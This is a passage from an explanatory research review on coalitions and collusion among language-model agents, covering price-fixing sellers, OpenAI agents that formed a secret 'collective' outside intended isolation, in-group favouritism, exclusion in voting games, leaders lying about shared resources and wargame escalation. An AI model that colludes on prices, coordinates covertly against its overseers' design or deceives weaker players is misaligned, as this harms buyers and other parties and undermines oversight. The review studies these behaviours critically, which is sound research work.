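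Emergence AI suggests that Claude agents learned coercion from their neighbours in the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by agent attributes three thefts or acts of violence to them, out of 8,168 actions. All three were by one agent, whose role was to take risks that others avoid. That is too few to show that it learned from anyone, and Emergence AI itself cautions against causal claims. (The breakdown adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352.)

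### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and has had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 of them and found 50 forums about religion. The most notable, Crustafarianism, had its own theology and sacred texts but only 51 subscribers. Talk of tribal identity declined within days.

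*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) explains that people can steer their agents on Moltbook through a file that sets the agent's identity and interests. A few owners with similar ideas could start an apparent sect this way. Copying is another likely cause, since *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found shallow exchanges and much templated or duplicated text.

*MoltNet* (2026) offers somewhat stronger evidence that groups form. It studied 148,000 agents and found that agents adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. But objecting takes almost no effort, and agents also objected outside their own communities, so the norms did not clearly separate members from outsiders.

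### Sellers who agree on prices

Sellers who agree not to undercut one another form a coalition, and buyers pay higher prices as a result. If nothing enforces the agreement, it is also an alliance, because each seller can gain by secretly charging a little less.

Suppose $n$ identical sellers can earn a joint profit of $\Pi$ per round by keeping prices high. Each gets $\Pi/n$. A seller that undercuts takes all of $\Pi$ once, and then earns nothing if the others respond by competing. With a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping the agreement pays if

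$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta}\ge \Pi,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge 1-\frac1n.$$

Larger cartels are harder to sustain because their members must put more weight on future profits. Three sellers need a discount factor of at least 2/3, and five need at least 4/5. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found this pattern among patient language-model sellers, whose prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing language models with a simple kind of reinforcement learner eliminated the collusion.

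*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* let agents negotiate such agreements. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send messages. The prompts told them to maximise profit but did not mention coordination. Sellers proposed minimum prices, warned one another against undercutting and took turns to make the best trade. OpenAI's o3 scored each model's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

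Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. If a buyer bids $93 and the seller raises its asking price from $50 to $70, the price rises from $71.50 to $81.50, and the seller gains $10 at the buyer's expense. A seller can do this without other sellers' help, provided it still finds a buyer, so high asking prices do not prove that sellers had an agreement.

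The o3 scores also cover conduct other than seller cartels. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer repeatedly arranged to trade at $52, and the seller's conduct scored 9. Such a pair may shut out other traders, but in many markets a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are just bargaining. The prompts may also have made the agents less cautious, because they included a statement that another system handled risk checks.

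A price agreement can even hurt the sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but often earned less overall in sessions with more collusion, even though buyers faced inflated prices.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines a cartel as a group of sellers who would respond to undercutting by lowering their own prices enough to make it unprofitable. Prices and messages alone don't show whether sellers would do this, but an experimenter can test it by making one seller undercut the others and recording their response. If the others keep their prices high, no one is enforcing an agreement, and they may have misread the market.

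### Agents that gave up their own chances

Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation came to call themselves a "collective". METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate, and published the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

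How strongly this shows loyalty depends on how much the agents had to lose, since an agent with a 2% chance of success gives up little by helping others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the group recruited agents whose results were already compromised or whose runs were nearly over. One reasoned that its utility was perhaps "already near zero", which made sacrifice rational.

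i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that another agent doubted the sacrifice was worthwhile and agreed only after repeated encouragement. In the article, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that models may learn to be agreeable, imitate self-sacrifice in human writing, or have been rewarded for group success in training. An experimenter could test how loyal agents are by giving them a harmless task and varying each agent's chance of success and whether its peers encourage it. Agents that refuse to make the sacrifice whenever their own chances are good are not very loyal.

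### Favour towards members at a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents would give up points to favour their own group. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, and in one version it could keep points for itself.

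A group label alone led GPT-4.1 mini to give its own group 6.2 points more than the other group when it had ten points to divide and could keep none. The gap fell to 1.8 points when the model could keep some for itself. Part of this drop occurred because it kept about four points, leaving only six to divide. That alone would have reduced the gap to 3.7 points, so the option to keep points also cut the remaining favouritism by about half.

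With points at stake, the ten rounds of shared history widened the gap by 3.8 points, and by 3.5 points between two strangers who carried the groups' labels. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. When everyone in the history had split their points evenly, all 15 OpenAI models showed little or no favouritism. When an agent's own group had favoured the other side, all 15 did the same. GPT-6 Astra almost always split evenly in live games, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which both groups favoured themselves.

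Copying can therefore produce a real faction if agents copy favours that leave the giver worse off, as well as words. But the size of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini, while nine stronger models kept a gap of more than two points with every wording.

### Exclusion of outsiders

A faction should also treat outsiders differently. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families choose a leader or vote one another out. All agents had the same goal, and none gained by supporting its own family. In each round, an agent voted and sent its vote to two others. The researchers linked agents that adopted each other's votes, used a program to find clusters in this network, and scored how well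 the clusters matched the families, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

Without family labels, scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in leader elections and from 0.55 to 0.76 when agents voted one another out. Del Giudice and colleagues then gave agents false labels, and the clusters matched these much more closely than the real families. Arbitrary colours also produced clusters. Similar writing styles cannot explain this, because an agent's style depends on its real model.

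The labels lowered the success rate across the strictly cooperative tasks from 96% to 81%, and groups needed 30% more rounds. But no agent was individually penalised for favouring its own label, and Chen's results suggest that the effect might shrink if agents were. Agents may also have used the labels as a simple way to choose between otherwise indistinguishable agents.

Counting votes against outsiders would show more directly whether clusters protect their members. Three agents start with each of the three labels, so six of an agent's eight possible targets are outsiders at first. If agents voted at random, they would therefore pick an outsider 75% of the time, and only a higher rate would suggest exclusion.

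### Survival when members are replaced

Replacing members shows whether agents are attached to a group or to particular individuals. When Chen hid the labels, agents still favoured their former partners. When Chen also renamed those partners, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models, so the agents had been recognising individuals. When the labels were visible, changing the names made little difference.

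Agents did not treat newcomers as full members right away. Agents on 11 models gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one. Established members rarely left. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups, and agents on eight models never accepted one. An invitation from the richest other group was more effective, persuading 93% of GPT-4o agents but at most 3% of agents on several stronger models. But after five rounds of mistreatment by their own group, at least 92% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave.

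*Sticky Collusion* (2026) applies the replacement test to price agreements. It saves a market's history after collusion has formed, then continues the market from that point with a partner replaced. Every version starts from the same history, so differences between versions cannot come from how the collusion began.

No new agent joined any of the towns in *Emergence World*, so the study could not apply this test to their relationships. An experimenter could save a town, replace one member of a suspected faction with a fresh agent, and run the unchanged town alongside it. If the other members still help the replacement at a loss to themselves, they are supporting the group, but if they stop, they were probably supporting only the agent who left.

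## Testing whether agents combine against the leader or leave out the weak

When players form a group that excludes someone, the weaker ones might unite against whoever is ahead, or the group might leave out whoever it can most easily do without. Either choice can be sensible for a selfish player, depending on the game. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) describes the first pattern as the normal course of the board game Risk, where the others combine against a dominant player until a new one emerges, and then turn on that one.

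### A three-way duel

In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyse a duel between three players. Each turn, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and eliminates it with a fixed probability. For example, player A might always hit, while B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time. The last survivor wins.

Once two players remain, each wins in proportion to its hit chance. C beats B with probability $0.5/1.3\approx0.38$, but beats A with probability only $0.5/1.5\approx0.33$. Everyone would rather face the weaker rival at the end, and a miss changes nothing, so each player should aim at the stronger of its two rivals whatever the others do. A therefore aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. The chances of survival follow in three steps:

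1. On any turn, A eliminates B with probability $1/3$, and B or C eliminates A with probability $(0.8+0.5)/3$. Nobody aims at C.
2. Turns on which everyone survives simply repeat. The first player out is therefore A with probability $1.3/2.3\approx0.57$ and B with probability $1/2.3\approx0.43$.
3. Multiplying by the chances in the final duel gives

$$P_A=\frac{1}{2.3}\cdot\frac{1}{1.5}\approx0.290,\qquad P_B=\frac{1.3}{2.3}\cdot\frac{0.8}{1.3}\approx0.348,$$

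$$P_C=\frac{1}{2.3}\cdot\frac{0.5}{1.5}+\frac{1.3}{2.3}\cdot\frac{0.5}{1.3}\approx0.362.$$

When all three aim at their strongest rival, A, the best shooter, is the least likely to survive. If they chose their targets at random, A would survive 43% of the time, B 35% and C 22%. Aiming at the strongest rival lowers A's chance of survival by about 14 percentage points, raises C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged.

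B and C have no agreement, because Amengual and Toral rule out pacts. As with voting blocs, attacks on the leader would be evidence of an agreement only if they were more frequent than in games without messages.

C also gains very little by aiming at A. If it aimed at B instead, it would survive 35.1% of the time rather than 36.2%, although A's chances would rise from 29% to 43%. A reinforcement learner would have to play about 15,000 games with each target to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. So a weak agent that doesn't attack the leader may not have learned that it should.

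The order of turns also matters. Amengual and Toral show that when C, the weakest player, always shoots first, followed by B and then A, C may do best to miss on purpose. With the same hit chances, C survives 54% of the time by missing but only 33% by firing at A, because if C hits A, B will shoot at C next. A weak player that doesn't attack the leader may therefore be trying to survive rather than submitting to the leader.

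### Why a proposer may drop either one

A vote over a fixed prize works differently, because nobody has to survive a later fight, and a selfish proposer simply buys the cheapest votes it needs. Suppose three players have fallback payoffs of 10, 20 and 30 points. A random draw picks one of them to propose a division of 100 points, and if the vote fails they all get their fallbacks. Under majority rule, the proposer pays only the lower of the other two players' fallbacks, and under unanimity it pays both. The expected payoffs are:

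| Fallback payoff | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 23 |
| 20 | 37 | 33 |
| 30 | 30 | 43 |

The player with the best fallback does best under unanimity and worst under majority rule, where nobody ever offers it enough to win its vote. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies a longer game in which each failed round may end the negotiations. In that game, a better fallback always raises a player's expected payoff under unanimity but can lower it under majority rule. Agranov and colleagues report that human proposers in the paper's experiments were also more likely to exclude the player with the higher fallback. Proposers' search for partners who will accept less may help explain why reinforcement learners' shares were so nearly equal on unequal boards.

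A player can also be excluded for being weak. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Güth and Van Damme in which one responder could veto the offer and the other had no say. Proposers made their offers to the responder with the veto and gave the other very little.

A proposer may leave out a strong player because it would demand a larger share for its vote, or a weak one because its vote isn't needed. An experimenter has to say whether strength means a better fallback, more votes, or a greater threat later in the game before testing whether agents exclude the strong or the weak.

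### Language models under majority rule and unanimity

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested how the voting rule affects whom language models leave out. Three copies of one model each represented a group, with instructions to maximize its payoff. One copy, the proposer, picked a final offer from a menu of plans, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received its fallback payoff.

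GPT-4.1 played 18 games, each with eight possible plans, under both majority rule and unanimity. In 12 of the games, the three groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan would leave all three better off than the fallback. The proposer made an opening offer and the other two players made counteroffers. Ali then ran the final stage twice, once showing only the plans the players had named and once also showing their messages, so these 12 games gave 24 final offers under each rule.

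Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group with less than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. Unanimity therefore prevented harmful exclusion mostly by preventing agreement. The other players made 24 counteroffers under unanimity but never proposed the plan that would have benefited all three. In the other six games, where the groups' interests were aligned, every final offer passed.

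Across all 18 games, requiring unanimity still raised the worst-off group's payoff by an average of 5.1 points on a 100-point scale. Showing the messages did not clearly change how much proposers conceded.

Ali then tested another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on a simpler menu of four plans, always requiring unanimous approval. The model first had to show that it could identify its own best payoff and vote correctly. In each of 60 games, the player who stood to lose most from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

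| Plan | Proposer | Player making the request | Third player | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one also received the counts in the last column. With the counts, 31 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that helped everyone, compared with six without them, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). In an earlier set of 60 games, such agreements rose from one to 37, but in that set only the copy with the counts received the reminder about votes.

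The voters never saw the counts. In all 60 games, the player making the request asked for a plan that would help everyone. The voters approved all 37 offers that did so, and the requesting player voted against all 83 offers that would have cost its group points. Someone who saw only the votes would think this player was the obstacle to agreement, when the proposer had ignored its compromise.

### Strategy or poor reasoning

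In the game in the table, offering 77, 33 and 71 would be a good strategy under majority rule, because the third player gains 29 points and can supply the second vote. Under unanimity, the same offer leaves the proposer with its fallback of 41 when it could have had 57. Leaving a player out was therefore a mistake under the proposer's own instructions, since the offer was final and the proposer could not have been holding out for a better deal.

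Without the counts, Qwen offered a plan that helped everyone in only six of the 60 games. Choosing uniformly at random would have produced about 30 such offers, because two of the four plans helped everyone. Qwen probably chose the plan with the highest payoff for itself and did not check who would vote for it.

With the counts, the proposer improved to the level of random choice, but this does not show that it had begun to reason about votes. As Ali points out, it could succeed by picking any plan marked "3". A selfish proposer that understood the vote would always choose the compromise that gave it more. Qwen chose that compromise 14 times and the requested plan 17 times, about the split expected from picking between the two at random.

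Ali replayed GPT-4.1's negotiations with a stronger aid, which gave the proposer a count of the groups that would gain and an instruction to assume that players vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 then proposed the compromise nine times instead of once. Ali did not put these offers to a vote.

These failures make the results under majority rule ambiguous. A proposer that wins a majority with the fewest concessions can make the same offer as one that proposes its favourite plan without counting votes. Nine of the 24 majority offers failed, so GPT-4.1 may have counted votes poorly there too. Both models date from 2025, and today's much stronger models may find the compromise without help. Testing the newer models under both rules would show whether they change their offers when they need another vote.

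### Advice on resisting a strong state

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models from 2024 to advise countries in 100 scenarios about alliances. Each scenario offered a choice between balancing, which means building up strength or joining others to counter a threat, and one of three alternatives: siding with the strong power (bandwagoning), leaving others to resist it (buck-passing), or seeking dominance.

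All seven models recommended balancing more often than any other strategy to each of the five main countries: the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom. Bandwagoning often came second or third. But a model that answered at random would also choose balancing half the time, and the three alternatives would share the other half. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this design raises the figure for balancing. A better measure would be how often a model chooses balancing when bandwagoning is the only alternative.

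Even that would not show that models favour joint action, because a country can balance by arming itself, without allies. Buck-passing, or leaving the work to others, also matters because a coalition against the leader fails if every member does it. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more than the other models did when advising China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) studies a case in which the strong state is an ally. Models play out a dispute in which the United States presses Denmark over Greenland. In theory, the United States should apply pressure and Denmark should give in, but the cooperation rate in the English-language baseline was 87%. The study also predicts a tipping point in NATO's response, because each ally should be willing to help Denmark only if enough others do. To test this, it compares how far the models escalate with and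 without Russia as a spoiler. This changes the threat from outside the alliance but not the number of committed allies. Telling one ally how many others have already committed, and raising that number one at a time, would test the prediction more directly.

### Attackers without targets and kings without opposition

In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. War broke out in 65% of games with two agents and 81% of games with three. This looks like evidence that a third player creates fear, but it also adds another potential attacker. If every agent attacked as often with two rivals as with one, and all agents were alike, the rate would rise to

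$$1-(1-0.65)^{3/2}\approx0.79.$$

The models differed greatly in how readily they attacked, so doing the same calculation separately for each model would give a somewhat lower figure. In any case, an attack in this game has no particular target, so two agents cannot combine against the third. Chupilkin tested messages only with two agents, where they reduced the war rate to 42.5%.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power than the rest. The agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, and the game ends if they leave less than $12. Three agents take up to $30 each, and then the leader sees what is left. A leader who is a "boss" can also take up to $30, while a "king" can take everything that is left. In another version, the king can lie to the others about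 the size of the pool.

Across eleven models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. The pool collapsed sooner with models whose leaders took more.

This harms the weaker players, but often doesn't benefit the king. Each agent earns a third of a point per dollar it takes and a quarter of a point per dollar left in the pool. If all four take $15, each earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the game. If the other three take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, the king gets 25 points and the game ends. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what the others left, and their games lasted one round. The four players together earned about 42 points in these games, compared with about 1,030 in games among equals.

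Borah attributes the collapses to the leader's behaviour rather than to failures of reasoning, because the models did well on separate questions about the rules. When asked to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more in the long run, all six models tested scored at least 92%. But a model that identifies the better plan when asked and doesn't follow it as king is still reasoning poorly when it acts. GPT-4o and o3 came closer to strategic exploitation. In examples that lasted 12 rounds, their kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, when no later rounds depended on the pool.

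The weaker agents could not talk to one another, punish the leader or form a coalition. Letting them cap the leader's share by a joint vote would test whether they act together against the leader.

### Looking for attacks on the leader in board games

Players can hold back a leader in Risk, Catan and Civilization, but studies of language models in these games have focused mainly on how well the models play. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) uses timed games of Risk that a player wins by controlling 65% of the territory. *Agents of Change* (2025) compares Catan agents with a scripted opponent.

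In their game based on Risk, O'Neill and colleagues measured how separate players kept the opponents they attacked from those they negotiated with. The average language-model agent scored 0.93 and people scored 0.85, so people were more willing to attack someone they had negotiated with. This does not show whether either group singled out the leader, and players would often have been unable to tell who was ahead because so much of the board was hidden.

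The records in *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) come closer to what is needed. They cover 307 eight-player games of Civilization V. Language models set their attitude to every rival on a scale from −100 to 100, and a separate program estimated each player's chance of winning on every turn. Researchers could use these records to check whether a model becomes more hostile to a rival as that rival pulls ahead. They should compare the same two players over time, because a leader may also be a neighbour the model was already in conflict with.

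In Risk, a leader holds more territory, so it will receive more attacks even from players who choose targets at random. If the leader owns 40% of the territories an agent could attack, only a share of attacks well above 40% suggests that the agent is targeting it. Catan's robber, which blocks production on one tile and steals a resource, makes the choice of victim easier to see. But the leader usually has more buildings, so a randomly placed robber would also hit it more often, and the experimenter should compare each choice with the other tiles available at the time.

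### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers can use a small voting game to vary strength, cost and the voting rule one at a time. In the baseline game, a proposer and two other players, B and C, divide 100 points. Each player has a fallback of 10 points, and an offer needs two yes votes, including the proposer's. The proposer can offer either player 11 points for their vote and keep 89. It has no reason to prefer B or C, so it should leave out each about equally often. The baseline is needed because one player can be left out even when all are identical, as happened in Gifting.

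The experimenter then makes one change at a time, always starting from the baseline.

| Change | What a capable selfish proposer does | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| B starts 85 points ahead, and the highest final total wins a bonus | Leaves out B | It overlooks the leader's threat |
| B starts 85 points ahead, with no bonus | Leaves out B and C equally often | It dislikes leaders, or sides with them |
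| B's fallback rises to 30 | Leaves out B | It misjudges the price of B's vote, or favours the strong |
| C loses its vote | Leaves out C | It cares about fairness, or does not count votes |
| The offer needs all three votes | Pays both and keeps 78 | It does not count votes |

In the first row, the proposer can get B's vote for no more points than C's, so its only reason to choose C is the threat from B, the leader. If the proposer gives B 11 points, B finishes with 96 and wins the bonus, but if it gives points to C instead, B stays on 85 and the proposer wins with 89.

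The experimenter can also use the second row to measure how many points an agent will give up to exclude the leader, by raising C's fallback in small steps and recording when the proposer switches to B. A proposer that still chooses C when C's fallback is 25 gives up 15 points to keep the leader out.

After these single changes, it is worth also testing a fallback of 30 for B under unanimity. The proposer then has to give B 31 points and C 11, so B should get a larger share because of the same fallback that got it excluded under majority rule.

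To distinguish strategy from poor reasoning, the experimenter can ask the proposer to predict each player's vote before it makes an offer. If the proposer expects a refusal and makes the offer anyway, it has not miscounted the votes. Asking for predictions may improve the offers, as Ali's counts did, so half the games should omit the question.

Agents' names can also affect whom they target. In an exclusion game run by Del Giudice and colleagues, one agent tried to rally eight votes against a member of another model family because this would cut that family from three agents to two. The families were the same size, so the target belonged to neither a dominant group nor a weak one. Neutral names, reassigned in every game, avoid this problem. Tests should also swap the positions of B and C in the prompt.

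About 50 independent games per version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in how often the proposer leaves out B. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 200.

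## Checking whether a result carries over to other settings

If agents keep leaving the weakest player out of coalitions in a voting game, the cause may be the voting weights, the rules, the other players or a single phrase in the prompt. An experimenter can find out by changing one of these at a time and checking whether the agents still exclude that player.

### New boards

A result doesn't carry over to a new setting if the agents keep doing the same thing when it no longer benefits them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability $p$. If every player pays a fair share of 20, each keeps the other 20. If nobody pays anything, each can expect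 to keep $40(1-p)$ on average, so paying is better for the group only if $p$ is above 1/2.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. An experimenter who tested only $p=0.9$ would have credited them with good judgement. But at $p=0.1$, a player who pays 20 keeps 20, when it could have expected to keep 36 by paying nothing.

A new setting for a coalition game can change the players' weights, the payoffs or the seat an agent plays. Mistral Small, for example, stopped reaching agreement in the construction negotiation when the scores changed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* measured betrayal only in models playing France, so the betrayal rates it reports may not hold for other powers.

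### New protocol

Changing the protocol can reverse a result, as it did in Wuhan when players agreed on the split after forming a coalition. But if several rules change at once, it is unclear which one changed the result.

In Payne's crisis games, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports mixed results from a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons once Red had an explicit objective to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

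One explanation is that the training data contain far more writing about escalation than about restraint. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may matter more. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It initially gave the players no goals, and it let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference was responsible.

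Researchers could test this by running four versions of one game, with or without an assigned objective and with moves either chosen from a menu or written freely. If agents escalate more when given the objective under both move formats, the instruction is a likely cause. Repeating all four versions with several models would show how much the result depends on the model. The same design would work for studying betrayal in Diplomacy.

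### New partners

Agents can do well among copies of themselves but badly with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot, a benchmark for reinforcement learners, tested for this by placing trained agents with co-players they had not met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that extended the idea to language-model agents.

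Twenty-five teams built agents around the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The scenarios included price haggling, a strike and an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 unseen ones. Most players in "resident" games were copies of the agent under test, while in "visitor" games the agent joined a majority of unfamiliar players and had to work out their conventions.

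The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is far behind today's models, so the design is now more useful than the scores. Most scenarios also rewarded cooperating with everyone, so a high score would not show that an agent can choose the right ally.

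Even one unfamiliar partner can change the outcome. In the pool game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes another problem, which is that agents tend to treat their own convention as the only natural one, even when a partner could reasonably read the signal differently.

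### Which mixtures of agents survive

Empirical meta-game analysis treats each whole agent as one strategy. The experimenter runs games with different mixtures of agents and estimates what each agent earns in each mixture. The experimenter then looks for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to another agent, or simulates a population in which players gradually copy those who earn more.

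The pool game shows why the size of the population matters. Suppose five players pay 20 units each and a sixth skips the last round and pays 18. The pool holds 118 units, so it misses the target. At $p=0.9$, each fair payer expects to keep $0.1\times20=2$ units, and the skipper expects to keep $0.1\times22=2.2$. If these six are the whole population, the skipper earns the most and the others copy it.

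Now put the skipper in a population of 30, with tables of six drawn at random. A fair payer shares a table with it 5 times in 29 and expects

$$\tfrac{24}{29}\times20+\tfrac{5}{29}\times2\approx16.9,$$

while the skipper still expects 2.2. Fair payment now spreads.

Huynh and colleagues found a similar reversal using payoffs from real games. Selection favoured Qwen in a population of six, but favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a population of 30 when risk was moderate or high. These winners could change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

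The games used in this analysis never had more than two different models at a table. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, of which 55 contain one or two models and 155 contain three or more. Two models can ally against a third only in those 155, so a meta-game about coalitions has to sample some of them.

A check of whether a result carries over to other settings should also include awkward scripted players. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, compared nine language-model variants with reinforcement-learning and scripted agents. It measured each agent's regret, meaning how much a player could gain by switching to a different agent. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

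### New model version

A finding about "GPT" or "Gemini" doesn't carry over if it disappears in the next release. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

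The paper's reported fall in cooperation to 1.5% at OpenAI comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not extend to all of OpenAI's models. The published rates imply that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from 49.7% to 93.7%. That is less than double, though Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

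Releasing a new model can change players' payoffs even if nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) built meta-games from the two-player negotiations in *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in ordinary language. A simulated regulator chose the rules that produced the fairest or most efficient equilibrium. In one example, a new model would have made the old rules less fair, so the regulator changed them. Neither player used the model under the new rules, but one player's payoff rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and the other's fell from 0.50 to 0.46. After 43% to 53% of simulated releases, the previously best rules were no longer best.

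### Reworded prompt

Rewording a game without changing its rules or payoffs should not change the result. The table shows the average number of units each player paid in the pool game. The first three columns combine games at 10% and 90% risk. The last two columns cover games with no risk, where paying could only lose a player money.

| Model | Original prompt | Hints at an equal split removed | Reworded | No risk | No risk, selfish goal stated |
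|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 40.0 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Grok seems to overpay with the original prompt, but it pays about a fair share after a rewording. Claude and Gemini pay into a pointless pool until they are told that only their own payoff matters. The original prompt never stated a goal, so they may have played to help the group. An experimenter who wants to study selfish bargaining should state the goal, then test several wordings of it.

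Translating a game is a stricter test of whether a result carries over. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Its cooperation rates should be read with care, because the text calls option A defection but the main payoff table makes A the cooperative choice. In the table for the smallest stakes, A is better for each player whatever the other does, and both do best when both choose it, so there is no dilemma. These may be misprints, but anyone reusing the data should check which table the models saw.

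### Renamed games and remembered strategies

Training data includes well-known games and advice on how to play them, so a model may recognise a game and repeat a familiar strategy. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma whose options were called Cooperate and Defect. With the labels Circle and Square, all four models played a noisy mixture. The smallest model's cooperation rose from 2% to 100% when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task. Words such as "ally" and "betray" could have similar effects in a coalition game.

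Recognising a game does not always distort a model's play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses and the counting game Nim without changing their structure. Models often recognised the games under the milder disguises, but they played about equally well when they did not recognise them.

Disguising a game can also fail to stop a model from using a memorised strategy, because the model may still recognise the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) therefore also changes the payoffs so that they no longer reward the familiar result. It classifies a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the new incentives, and as following the memorised strategy if at most 30% do.

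The same idea works for a three-player vote over 100 points. A model that has memorised Baron and Ferejohn's solution will offer one partner 33 points and keep 67. A tester can change the game to a single round in which, if the vote fails, the proposer gets 10 points and the other two get 40 each. The best selfish offer is now 41, which leaves the proposer 59. If the model still offers 33, a selfish partner will refuse and the proposer will get only 10.

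### People in place of agents

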